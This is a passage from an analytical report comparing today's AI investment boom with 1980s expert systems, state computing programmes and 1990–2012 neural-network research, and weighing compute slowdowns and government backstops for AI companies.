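Senator finds clear similarities with the present. He treats both expert systems and language models as ways of capturing human knowledge, though language models learn it from text instead of from programmers. He also sees the same rush of enthusiasm. At the AAAI conference, a leading meeting for AI research, the number of papers that mentioned large language models in their titles rose from two in 2023 to 264 in 2025. He cites a figure of more than $252 billion for corporate investment in AI in 2024.

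He mentions a claim that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots fail, which would suggest that disillusionment has already begun. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, objects that the projects used 2024 models and that the figures cover only custom tools for narrow tasks. Many people use general chatbots for their work instead. The 95% figure is therefore weak evidence about demand for current systems.

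Language models avoid some of the problems of 1980s expert systems. Nobody has to write thousands of rules by hand each year, and one model can help with many parts of a job. But developers still have to train or adapt models to keep their knowledge current. That takes compute, so a compute slowdown would affect the upkeep of language models in a way it could not have affected XCON's. A language model's errors are also harder to trace than an expert system's, because nobody can read the model's knowledge as a list of rules.

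AI has far more customers now, with hundreds of millions of people using it every week, although its revenue also has to cover much larger spending and debts. The hardware companies are stronger too. Senator points out that AI chips come from some of the best-funded companies in the world, above all Nvidia, whereas small firms made Lisp machines in small numbers. Sun won partly because its chips had the larger market. AI chips now have a huge market, so an ordinary processor is unlikely to overtake them in the same way.

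Specialised hardware has returned, along with companies that depend on a single market. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little apart from AI, and a company that builds data centres only to rent out AI chips is similarly exposed. When orders fell, LMI had no other business to support it, while Texas Instruments could absorb the loss.

### If demand holds, and if it fails first

In the 1980s, computing power never stalled while customers kept buying, so we can only infer the effects of such a stall from how the market worked. Customers with a profitable system would have little reason to abandon it. Digital kept extending XCON because it solved a costly problem, and would have done so on slower computers. Existing hardware would also keep its value for longer if new chips stopped getting much cheaper. Symbolics lost its market because rival machines improved so quickly, and owners of today's chips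 would face less of that pressure.

If compute growth slows while demand holds steady, slower progress or continued use of existing capacity is therefore more likely than a winter. But demand may depend on promised improvements. Buyers in the 1980s expected expert systems to perform like human specialists. If today's customers or investors are likewise paying for abilities that only much larger models would have, slower compute growth could itself disappoint them.

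If demand falls first, that slows compute growth even though chips keep improving. Suppose spending on AI chips fell as fast as Symbolics's product revenue did, by 45% over two years, or about ×0.74 a year. With price-performance rising ×1.4 a year, buyers would still get about as much new compute each year as before, since 0.74 × 1.4 is roughly 1.04. The total stock would keep growing, though more slowly than in the boom. The 45% figure probably overstates the fall in spending, since some of Symbolics's customers went to Sun. The damage would be greater if lenders withdrew at the same time.

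Prices would help distinguish weak demand from a limited supply of compute. In the late 1980s, workstation prices and Lisp-machine orders both fell, as expected when demand is weak. If the supply of compute were the constraint, chips would stay scarce and rental prices high. Optimistic forecasts would be a poor guide in either case, since forecasters were still predicting a market of up to $12 billion in the year Symbolics's sales peaked.

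## The state AI programmes of the 1980s and governments as a backstop

Japan, the United States, Britain and the European Community began large public programmes in advanced computing between 1982 and 1984. The programmes were still running when the Lisp-machine business collapsed in 1987, so their budgets show whether public money made up for the loss of private customers. This matters again because some people expect governments to act as a backstop for AI, by promising to cover losses or supply money if private finance fails.

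### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) wanted a computer that could reason from stored knowledge. Programmers would supply facts and rules, such as "a parent's parent is a grandparent", and the machine would work out what followed. The target was a prototype with 1,000 processors making between 100 million and a billion such inferences a second, according to *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993), a report from the US Office of Naval Research in Tokyo. MITI set up an institute with Japanese companies in 1982 and planned to finish the project in ten years.

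The institute's researchers built their own workstation and several parallel machines, which split a job among many processors. Prolog, the language they started with, could not run parts of a program at the same time, so they designed a new language that could. They used it to write an operating system and programs for theorem proving, legal reasoning and genetic data analysis.

MITI paid about ¥8 billion for the first three years of the Fifth Generation Computer Project, ¥22 billion for the next four and ¥21 billion for 1989 to 1991. It added a year for evaluation and improvements, at ¥3.6 billion, and closed the project in March 1993. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the total as ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million. The project ended because its planned term had run out.

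Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the project for showing that logic could be a single framework for designing both machines and software, and for the large gains from parallel processing. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thought the most valuable part was the original plan, which brought Japan's experts together, collected what was known abroad and passed the result to industry. Both evaluations come from the project's own archive, and most Western assessments were much less favourable.

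The project's large programs ran properly only on the institute's special machines, so the Japanese planned two more years of work to move them to ordinary Unix computers. The Lisp-machine makers had lost their customers to the same kind of computer.

### Strategic Computing in the United States

American officials cited the Japanese project to argue for one of their own. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency (previously ARPA), launched the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent $1 billion on it over ten years, on top of its usual computer research. According to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history based partly on the agency's internal records, many in Congress found the Japanese project more alarming than the Soviet Union.

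Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, expected better chips to lead to faster computers, and faster computers to better AI, until machines could see, speak and reason. The agency's director, Robert Cooper, wanted products that would convince Congress and the armed forces. The programme therefore promised a driverless land vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots and a battle-planning system for the Navy. All three needed expert systems far beyond any that existed. *ARPA and SCI*, an online review of Roland and Shiman's book, quotes a target of 30,000 rules, applied at 12,000 a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50–100 a second.

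Strategic Computing is a useful test of the compute-starvation account, because the faster hardware did arrive. By 1988 the Connection Machine, a parallel computer from the start-up Thinking Machines, could sustain 2–10 billion floating-point operations a second on large problems. Expert systems did not improve to match. Nobody built the general-purpose expert system that the military projects were supposed to share, and contractors went back to writing separate software for each task.

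Speech recognition did better. Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated a system with a 250-word vocabulary in January 1986, and by 1987 it could handle 1,000 words with 95% accuracy, though not yet at the speed of ordinary speech. The successful systems used statistical models instead of hand-written rules about the world. More computing power therefore helped where researchers had methods that could use it. This supports both McCarthy's view that AI lacked ideas and Moravec's view that some tasks, especially perception, needed far more computing.

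Several people wound down Strategic Computing for different reasons, starting with Congress and President Reagan, whose December 1985 law forced automatic spending cuts. Reagan exempted military pay and missile defence, so other defence programmes had to absorb more of the cuts. The administration had requested $142 million for Strategic Computing in 1986, but the programme got $104 million that it could spend freely.

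Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, cut AI funding because he thought the field was not ready. He wanted DARPA to wait for promising opportunities rather than struggle against obstacles. He thought AI still lacked both computing power and fundamental ideas, and compared spending more on the existing approach to trying to row to the moon. He favoured parallel computers, which were improving quickly. Stephen Squires, who led that work, increasingly pursued speed for its own sake. The government's new high-performance computing programme replaced Strategic Computing, which ended quietly on 30 June 1993.

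### Alvey and ESPRIT

Britain's Alvey programme began in 1983, also in response to the Fifth Generation project. It had a budget of about £350 million over five years, of which the government supplied roughly £200 million and industry the rest. The programme paid companies and universities to work together on chip design, software engineering, expert systems and better ways for people to use computers. It gave substantial new funding to British AI researchers, who had struggled for support since the Lighthill report.

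The projects produced research and trained staff, but they did not reverse the decline of the British computer industry. In 1990 the Japanese company Fujitsu bought control of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker. By then ministers had turned down a proposal for a successor programme on a similar or larger scale. They funded a much smaller one, partly because they thought companies should pay for research that was close to the market, and they expected the European programme to support more of the work.

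That programme, ESPRIT, started in 1984 with a first phase of about 1.5 billion ECU, the European currency unit of the time. The European Community and the participants each paid half. ESPRIT covered microelectronics, software, office systems and factory automation as well as AI, and it ran in several phases until 1998. Its breadth probably protected it, since disappointing expert systems affected only a small part of the work.

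### Whether public money cushioned the downturn

The figures below compare the Japanese and American budgets with the private market. The Japanese figures are yearly averages for each stage of the project.

| Year | Private AI market | Strategic Computing | Fifth Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Lisp-machine sales of $85 million | $68 million | ¥5.5 billion |
| 1986 | Lisp-machine sales of $200 million | $104 million | ¥5.5 billion |
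| 1987 | LMI goes bankrupt | $102 million | ¥5.5 billion |
| 1988 | Symbolics's product revenue 45% below 1986 | $132 million | ¥5.5 billion |
| 1990 | AI revenue of about $400 million, against forecasts of $2–12 billion | Under $100 million | ¥7 billion |
| 1993 | Symbolics goes bankrupt, by Phillips's date | Ends in June | Closes in March |

Total public spending held up well at first. Strategic Computing spending peaked in 1988, the year after LMI's bankruptcy, and Japanese spending was higher in 1989–1991 than before the crash. But governments plan their budgets years ahead, so some of this spending may have been planned before the crash rather than intended to support a weak market.

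Funding for the AI part of the American programme fell along with the private market. DARPA's combined spending on AI and robotics, inside and outside Strategic Computing, dropped from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Funding for expert systems rose to $5.2 million in 1988 before Schwartz cut it to $3 million by 1990. He also decided to end the agency's contracts with IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, so two of the main expert-system companies lost a government customer when private demand was already disappointing. Public officials saw the same poor results as private buyers and drew similar conclusions.

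The programme was large enough to matter, with a 1986 budget about half the size of the whole Lisp-machine market. It supported research well but did not create lasting commercial demand for the products that private customers were abandoning.

### What survived

The programmes trained many people. By autumn 1988 DARPA estimated that Strategic Computing had helped students earn 120 master's degrees and 100 doctorates. Ishikawa found that the Fifth Generation project employed about 100 young engineers. Watkins, citing a 1992 *New York Times* report, says it trained hundreds or perhaps thousands of people in advanced computer science. The larger number presumably includes people who passed through the project or worked for its member companies.

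Parallel computing also survived, although Thinking Machines, which made parallel computers, filed for bankruptcy in 1994. Its work and Intel's had shown that computers with many processors could be useful, but these machines remained hard to program for many tasks. DARPA's chip-making service, MOSIS, let students and researchers email a design and receive a working chip within two months for a few hundred dollars. MOSIS began before Strategic Computing, which used and supported it.

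Strategic Computing deserves less credit for networks. It widened researchers' access to ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, but the official in charge of networking kept his work out of the programme until the late 1980s. By then the National Science Foundation had taken the lead in networking.

The most valuable AI product may have been DART, a planning tool that the American military used to organise transport for the 1991 Gulf War. Its supporters claimed it saved enough to repay all the AI spending in Strategic Computing. *ARPA and SCI* points out that such a saving might reflect the cost of war, or the inefficiency of military planning, as much as the value of AI.

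Work often survived because officials moved it to another budget. High-performance computing programmes took over the parallel machines, and the armed forces took over some of the planning systems. A future government could rescue the useful parts of AI in the same way without rescuing the companies that developed them.

### The argument over a backstop since 2025

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that banks, private equity and perhaps government could help finance the company's chips. She used the word "backstop" for a government guarantee that would make borrowing cheaper, but said later that day that the word had muddied her point. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He argued that the country had at least five leading developers and that if one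 failed, others would replace it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, though it had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories.

Washington's position has since become less clear. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, June 2026) reported that the government might become a shareholder, and *OpenAI offers feds a stake, Anthropic gets out of AI model jail* (Hof, July 2026) reported OpenAI's offer. President Trump has also suggested taking a stake in Nvidia, according to Horowitz's *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, a column that opposes any rescue. Horowitz adds that Nvidia's board reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, after he resigned in November and Trump put pressure on the company. A stake would give the government a financial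 reason to keep a company alive, but it would not be a backstop, because the government would not be promising to repay anyone's loans.

So far, companies have provided the guarantees. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments on an Ohio data-centre campus for OpenAI, according to *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* (Minevich, 2026). OpenAI is also one of Nvidia's customers. If demand for AI fell, Nvidia would lose chip sales just as lenders began to claim on its guarantees, so this kind of backstop is weakest when it is most needed.

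CoreWeave, which rents out computing power from Nvidia chips, has become the main test case. On 15 October 2026 Huang said that the company needed no backstop from Nvidia and that its cost of capital was falling. That day, the price of insurance against a CoreWeave default implied a more than 60% chance of default within five years (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang says CoreWeave needs no backstop*).

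Accounts of Nvidia's commitments to CoreWeave also conflict. Minevich describes an agreement to buy unsold capacity until 2032. According to MarketBeat's *CoreWeave Sees Under $5 Billion in New Capital Needed for 2027 Backlog*, CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said that Nvidia was providing no backstop for its data-centre capacity. But he mentioned a $6 billion contract from 2025, under which other customers were now using all the capacity. Minevich and Agrawal may be describing the same deal.

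CoreWeave seems to lack affordable finance more than it lacks customers. *CoreWeave Faces a $10 Billion Debt Wall as Nvidia Rethinks Its Backing* (Faisal, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $3.66 billion, up 168% in a year, but interest of $846 million, more than twice adjusted operating income. Private lenders were still willing to lend against a good contract. NDTV Profit's *CoreWeave Kicks Off Sale Of $4.3 Billion Loan Tied To Meta* describes a loan secured on chips that Meta has contracted to use, at 3.25 percentage points above a benchmark rate, while some of CoreWeave's ordinary bonds yielded about 16.7%.

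A government guarantee could help here by lowering the interest rate. It would have done little for Symbolics, whose customers had found cheaper machines elsewhere. If AI demand weakened too, today's companies would be closer to Symbolics's position, and a guarantee would mostly move their losses to taxpayers.

### Public money compared with private spending

Governments have committed large sums, but much of the money is for chip factories rather than data centres. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided about $52.7 billion over five years for chip manufacturing and research. China put 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, into the third phase of its national chip fund in 2024. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres, as part of a €200 billion investment target that relies mostly on private money.

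The Gulf states act mainly as investors. The Abu Dhabi fund MGX was one of the first backers of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns the AI company Humain. The Gulf states could keep investing if others stopped, but they have not promised to rescue the industry as a whole.

The American, Chinese and European sums total about $120 billion over several years. A full count would be higher, especially in China, where local governments and state banks also support the industry. By comparison, the rating agency S&P expects six American companies to have a combined capital expenditure of $1.3 trillion in 2027 alone, according to *When Tech Giants Become "Shadow Banks"* (Xu, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

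If those six companies halved their spending while price-performance kept improving ×1.4 a year, the compute they bought would fall to ×0.7 of the previous year's amount. If the US government then spent the entire CHIPS Act sum on AI computing in a single year, the total would rise only to about ×0.76. Replacing all the lost spending would take $650 billion a year.

The same amount of public money can support more spending as a guarantee than as a direct purchase. If a government agreed to absorb the first 10% of losses on a group of loans, $50 billion could support $500 billion of lending. But private lenders would have to believe that losses would stay near 10%, and they would be least likely to believe it in a crash. If they didn't, the government would have to cover more of the loans, and its potential cost would approach their full value.

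### The case for and against a rescue

Defence is the most durable argument for public support. The armed forces need computing power whatever investors think, and DART shows that a military system can justify its cost without a commercial market. But defence needs would justify buying or protecting only a limited amount of capacity, not maintaining the growth rate of the whole industry.

Supporters also argue that the United States can't let China overtake it. Congress funded Strategic Computing out of fear of Japan, and the American lead over Japan in AI and software grew during the programme. Roland and Shiman credit the growing lead partly to Strategic Computing and partly to private companies and other public programmes, and note that some of Strategic Computing's supporters thought the Japanese had chosen the wrong approach. Competition can bring in funding quickly, but a rival's spending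 is poor evidence that its technology works. China is a stronger competitor in AI now than Japan was then, so officials would find it harder to dismiss the threat.

Risk to the financial system gives governments a more urgent reason to act. Minevich cites a Morgan Stanley forecast of nearly $570 billion in AI-related debt issued in 2026, more than double the 2025 amount. Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund warns, in Xu's article, that one company's losses could spread quickly because AI companies invest in each other and depend on each other's orders. But Xu also reports that investors still charge highly rated companies very little extra interest for risk. The strain is mostly on weaker borrowers such as CoreWeave, and governments rarely rescue such companies unless banks are also in danger.

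Even rescuing the banks might not restore investment in AI. After 2008 the American government kept the country's largest banks from failing, but house-building stayed depressed for years because there were too many houses and too few buyers. A similar rescue after an AI crash could protect depositors and lenders while orders for new chips remained low.

Politics would limit any direct support for AI companies. Horowitz, on the right, attacks the idea of a bailout, while The Standard's *CoreWeave sparks AI cloud stock rally, lifts Nvidia* reports that several winning candidates in the Democrats' midterm victory had campaigned for a halt to new data centres. Officials who favour particular companies also risk their jobs. The Bush administration removed DARPA's director, Craig Fields, in 1990 after he used agency money to support an American company that was talking to Japanese investors. In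 1993 congressional auditors criticised the agency for favouring Intel and Thinking Machines, and Squires lost his post that August.

A government is therefore more likely to protect banks, defence computing and perhaps a few companies than to replace private investment. That could keep existing chips running and some researchers employed, making a full AI winter less likely. Compute growth would still slow sharply, because such support would pay for very little new capacity.

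## Neural-network research from 1990 to 2012, when computing power was short

The public programmes of the 1980s mostly paid for computers and software that reasoned with logic. A much smaller group of researchers worked on neural networks, which learn from examples. They continued after 1990 and found better methods, despite having little money and machines too slow for their work. Their record is the closest historical test of the plateau prediction that better algorithms keep AI improving slowly while compute is scarce.

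### A small field with few patrons

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results, applies a nonlinear function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. Backpropagation, the training method that made neural networks popular in the 1980s, works back through the layers from the error in the network's answer to calculate how changing each weight would change the error. The program then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over many examples.

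Neural networks lost popularity in the 1990s, mainly because researchers struggled to train networks with many layers. They joked that putting "neural networks" in a title made it harder to get a paper into NIPS, a leading conference on the subject. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto later did the most to end this isolation. In a reprint of their 2012 paper *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, they write that the leading computer vision conference had rejected work by Yann LeCun, another pioneer, on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

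The main rivals to neural networks were support vector machines, which find the boundary that separates two classes of examples with the widest possible gap. This calculation has a single best solution and works well with few examples, which suited the computers and datasets of the time. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) describes how work on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 handwritten digits, moved towards increasingly complex support vector machines.

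The best-known funder of this research was the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). According to CIFAR (2024), Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others successfully proposed a programme on neural computation in 2004. Hinton directed it until 2013 (CIFAR, *Geoffrey Hinton*), and it received about $10 million over ten years. In 2024, OpenAI spent about 5,000 times the programme's average yearly budget on research and development compute. A Swiss government commission and a private company funded Cireşan's group, which produced several of the early results on graphics cards.

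Researchers also lacked suitable software and hardware. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes how Lisp and Prolog, the languages AI researchers favoured, made neural networks cumbersome to write. It adds that the Connection Machine and Japan's Fifth Generation computers suited logic programs better than neural networks. Several groups built chips for neural networks in the 1990s, but without a consumer market they could not afford to keep improving them.

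### What researchers found in the lean years

LeCun's speciality was the convolutional network, in which a small filter slides across an image and uses the same weights at every position. The layered design dates from around 1980, and LeCun's group combined it with backpropagation in 1989. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (LeCun et al., 1989) reported a 1% error rate on digits from US zip codes when the system could reject about 9% of them.

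Small, shared filters save a lot of compute. In the 2012 Toronto network, usually called AlexNet, the first layer has 290,400 units and receives an image of 150,528 numbers. Connecting every unit to every number would take about 44 billion weights. The layer uses 96 shared filters, each covering 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, so it needs only about 35,000 weights, and each unit does 363 multiplications instead of 150,528.

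In 1991 Sepp Hochreiter identified a mathematical reason that deep networks were hard to train. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by a factor at each layer. If that factor is 0.25, the signal shrinks to about a millionth of its size after ten layers, and the early layers barely learn. Networks that read a sequence step by step have the same problem, because the signal shrinks with each step. In 1997 Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published long short-term memory (LSTM), which stores a running value and carries it forward largely unchanged, with learned gates controlling what enters and leaves. This allows the error signal to persist over hundreds of steps.

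In 2006, Hinton's group proposed layer-by-layer pretraining for networks with many layers. This method trains the first layer on unlabelled examples until it captures their main patterns, then trains the second layer on the first layer's output, and so on. Ordinary training with labelled examples then starts from useful weights instead of random ones.

Rectified linear units, which Nair and Hinton recommended in 2010, output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The slope for positive inputs is always one, so the signal does not shrink there. The Toronto researchers found that a small network of these units reached 25% training error in a sixth of the steps that the same network needed with the older S-shaped curve. In 2012 Hinton's group added dropout, which switches off each unit with probability one half at every training step. Because no unit can then depend on particular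 others, the network is less prone to memorise the training examples. Dropout also roughly doubles the number of training steps needed.

The record error rate on MNIST fell only from 0.40% in 2003 to 0.39% by 2007, a difference of one digit in 10,000. A convolutional network trained on artificially warped copies of the digits set the 2003 record, and pretraining produced the later improvement. MNIST is a poor test of whether progress had stalled, because many of the digits that the best systems still misread were ambiguous to people too.

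### What graphics cards made possible

Graphics processing units (GPUs) draw video-game images by doing the same simple arithmetic on many points at once, and training a neural network uses the same kind of arithmetic. Ordinary processors do it slowly because the data has to wait for a single channel to memory. According to Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), the large and competitive games market brought GPU prices down. Until 2007, people who wanted to use a GPU for other work had to rewrite the problem as a series of drawing operations. That year Nvidia released CUDA, which let people program its GPUs in a language similar to C.

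In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) found that an Nvidia GTX 280 graphics card was up to 70 times as fast as a dual-core processor at layer-by-layer pretraining. For a model with 45 million weights, the card processed a million examples in about 29 minutes, while the processor took more than a day. Earlier networks of this type had between 1.6 million and 3.8 million weights, and the card made networks with 100 million weights practical.

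Cireşan and colleagues used the same card in 2010 to test whether deep networks needed pretraining or only more training time. They trained plain networks from random weights and warped the 60,000 MNIST digits afresh on every pass, so the networks rarely trained on the same image twice. The best network had a record error rate of 0.35%, though this was only four fewer errors per 10,000 digits than the previous record. More importantly, the result showed that plain backpropagation could match the complicated methods. They measured a 40-fold speed-up from the card, so the run would have taken about six months on an ordinary processor.

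Cireşan, Meier and colleagues then ran convolutional networks on GPUs in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (2011), setting records on two collections of object photographs with error rates of 2.53% on NORB and 19.51% on CIFAR-10. Later that year, the group's GPU-trained networks won a contest to recognise traffic signs. According to Schmidhuber's *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), the networks made half as many errors as people and a sixth as many as the best method without neural networks.

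AlexNet applied the approach to a much harder task. ImageNet's annual contest provided 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as correct if the right label was among a system's five best guesses. In 2012, AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The 15.3% came from averaging seven networks, two of which had also trained on a larger collection of 15 million images. The error rate of a single network without the extra data was still only 18.2%. On the 2010 version of the test, researchers using hand-designed methods had reduced the error rate from 28.2% to 25.7% in about two years, and AlexNet reduced it to 17.0%.

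| Network | Year | Weights | Hardware | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's zip-code reader | 1989 | 9,760 | Sun-4/260 workstation | 3 days |
| Raina and colleagues | 2009 | 100 million | One GTX 280 | About a day |
| Cireşan and colleagues | 2010 | 12.1 million | One GTX 280 | 4.8 days |
| AlexNet | 2012 | 60 million | Two GTX 580 | 5–6 days |

In all four cases the researchers waited between a day and a week. They decided how long they were willing to wait, and the hardware determined how large a network they could train in that time. The Toronto researchers said so themselves, and expected to get better results simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets.

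Rough estimates show how much AlexNet depended on each advance. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) reports a speed-up of more than 50 per GPU, so two GPUs would make training about 100 times faster. Without GPUs, training AlexNet would have taken about a year and a half. With GPUs but without rectified linear units, it would have taken about a month, if the sixfold saving from those units held for a network of that size. Without either, it would have taken nine years. GPUs made the larger difference by far, but rectified linear units cut training from about a month to less than a week, which matters to anyone who has to repeat the run many times.

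Adding more CPUs was a poor substitute for using GPUs. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats in video frames. A year later, according to Hooker, another team solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

### Karpathy's re-creation of the 1989 digit reader

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, then director of AI at Tesla, rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network for reading handwritten zip codes and added modern methods one at a time. Training the original took three days on a Sun-4 workstation, and Karpathy's laptop repeated it in about 90 seconds. The original digits seem to be lost, so he used MNIST digits shrunk to the same size, and his error before adding the modern methods differs slightly from LeCun's.

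| Version | Mistakes on 2,007 test digits | Error |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun's published result | 102 | 5.00% |
| Karpathy's re-creation | 82 | 4.09% |
| Modern error measure and weight-update rule | 72 | 3.59% |
| The same, plus slightly shifted copies of the digits | 43 | 2.19% |
| The same, plus dropout and rectified linear units | 32 | 1.59% |
| 1989 methods with seven times the data | 54 | 2.74% |
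| Modern methods with seven times the data | 24 | 1.25% |

With the network size and dataset fixed, modern methods removed about 60% of the mistakes. More data alone removed about a third, and the two together removed about 70%. Adding the data after the modern methods prevented only eight more mistakes, a difference that could be partly due to chance. The weight-update rule is newer than 2012, but most of the gain came from dropout, rectified linear units and training on shifted copies of the examples, which researchers already had by then.

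A 60% reduction in mistakes over 33 years averages only about 3% a year. The modern version also took almost four times as long to train, which would have meant about 12 days in 1989. The larger dataset needed some 30 times as much computation as the original run, or about three months on the Sun workstation, so LeCun's group could hardly have used that many digits even if somebody had labelled them.

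These figures don't include the computing time needed to find the methods. Karpathy knew from later research which changes were worth trying, and he could test each one in minutes. In 1989, trying 30 variants at 12 days each would have occupied a workstation for about a year, which is another example of Moravec's point about experimental compute.

Karpathy ran out of improvements at this scale. He tried a miniature version of a transformer, the design behind today's language models, but it couldn't match the convolutional network. He noted that several other modern inventions matter only in much larger networks. These scale-dependent improvements would hardly have helped LeCun. Karpathy thought any further large gain would need a bigger network, but he didn't train one.

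### Did ideas accumulate, or wait for proof?

One reading of these years is that researchers built up ideas that became useful once computers were fast enough. In *Deep Learning*, Schmidhuber (2019) claims that his laboratory in Munich published many of the ideas behind the later revolution within a single year, 1990–1991. He has a personal stake in the claim, but the general point doesn't depend on who came first. AlexNet used convolution and backpropagation from the 1980s and quickly reached a huge audience. Most vision researchers switched to deep networks within a year or two, and by 2015 the error rate was about a third of AlexNet's. Such fast progress would be hard to explain if researchers had still had to invent the basic methods.

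On the other reading, most of the ideas were of little use before 2009 because nobody could tell which of them worked. Hooker argues this most fully, pointing out that the main components of deep learning existed for decades before most researchers accepted them and attributing much of the delay to unsuitable hardware. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, likewise describes the histories of neural networks and hardware as inseparable. *Building high level features*, the paper on Google's cat experiment, noted that researchers usually shrank their models and datasets to finish training in a practical time, which stopped the networks from learning the more abstract features.

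Small experiments could also mislead researchers. In 2006 deep networks seemed no better than shallow ones, and many people concluded that training deep networks from random weights was too difficult. The Toronto researchers later wrote that this conclusion was mistaken, and that deep networks had needed far more labelled data and "hugely more computation". Layer-by-layer pretraining, the most celebrated advance of the 2000s, largely worked around a problem that more computing power removed. AlexNet's main networks did not use it, though their inventors still expected it to help.

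The second reading explains the timing better. The most effective change in 2010 was to run an old algorithm for longer, and Cireşan and colleagues concluded that hardware progress might matter more than advances in algorithms. But compute alone would not have been enough. The Toronto researchers called ImageNet's labelled photographs "the essential missing ingredient", and building such a large collection required both the web and people to label the pictures.

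If small experiments can show which ideas work, a compute slowdown should bring the predicted plateau. If many ideas work only at large scale, researchers would produce plenty of promising ideas without being able to tell which were good. Measured capability would then flatten more than the number of new ideas suggested, and could jump when larger computers arrived. Modern estimates of algorithmic progress can't show which case is right, because they come from years when compute was also growing fast.

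### How far the comparison holds

Computing power was scarce in these years but growing quickly. Cireşan and colleagues put the rise in raw computing power per euro at 100- to 1,000-fold a decade, or about ×1.6 to ×2 a year. At that rate, a euro would have bought at least 25,000 times as much computing in 2012 as in 1990. At ×1.4 a year, the current rate of growth in what a flat budget buys, the gain would have been about 1,600-fold.

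However, neural-network researchers did not get the full benefit of faster hardware until they switched to GPUs. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that processor cores had become at least 20 times as fast since the late 1990s, which could mean growth of as little as 30% a year. The 40-fold speedup from a graphics card therefore equalled up to 15 years of progress in processors. For most of the period, these researchers may have had slower growth in computing power than a flat budget would buy today, followed by a sudden jump.

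The jump in computing power came from outside the field. Video-game players had paid for the development of chips that happened to suit neural networks, and researchers could buy them in shops. Today's developers already use GPUs and other chips designed for AI, so they have no obvious similar source of cheap computing power.

Far more people work on AI now than in 2004, so they should find more improvements, even if many of them do the same work. But a few researchers could run the decisive experiment of 2012 on two gaming graphics cards. If the next decisive experiment takes a large share of a leading company's chips, only a few organisations will be able to run it, and during a slowdown they would have less capacity to spare for unproven ideas.

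The historical record is also biased towards ideas that succeeded. Convolutional networks and LSTM look like patient investments because hardware eventually suited them. Ideas that hardware never suited are harder to find, and Hooker admits that nobody can easily say which would have succeeded on different machines. She thinks specialised chips are making the problem worse. Her example is the capsule network, an alternative to the convolutional network that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on GPUs and similar chips. In a slowdown, developers would search for new algorithms using chips designed for the current ones.

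## The railway and telecom busts, which left capacity behind

Investors who lose money by building too much of something useful can subsidise its later users, much as video-game players paid for the chips behind the neural-network results of 2012. The usual examples of such overbuilding are the British railway mania of the 1840s and the telecom boom that ended around 2001. They are the main historical evidence for the prediction that AI could keep advancing on capacity already built.

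Railways and the internet are general-purpose technologies, meaning that they spread through most of the economy, keep improving, and lead the industries that adopt them to innovate. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg popularised the term in the 1990s. A grocer near a new railway station, for instance, can start selling fresh fish from the coast. The railway company earns only the freight charge, and the rest of the gain goes to the grocer and the customers. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that American companies kept 3.7% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. A technology can therefore be well worth building even if its investors lose their money.

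In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, Carlota Perez describes a pattern in which financiers pay for a hurried installation of new infrastructure, a crash follows, and ordinary businesses then spend decades putting the infrastructure to use. Odlyzko (2010) doubts parts of her account in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, partly because she leaves out a smaller railway mania in the 1830s. Share prices collapsed in that one too, but many of the lines were profitable within a few years. He thinks this success misled the investors of the 1840s, who took falling prices for another temporary setback.

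### The railway mania of the 1840s

Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway in 1843. Parliament approved another 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Nearly all the money came from individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. Investment peaked in 1847 at £43.9 million, or 7.3% of national output, which was more than twice what Britain spent on its armed forces.

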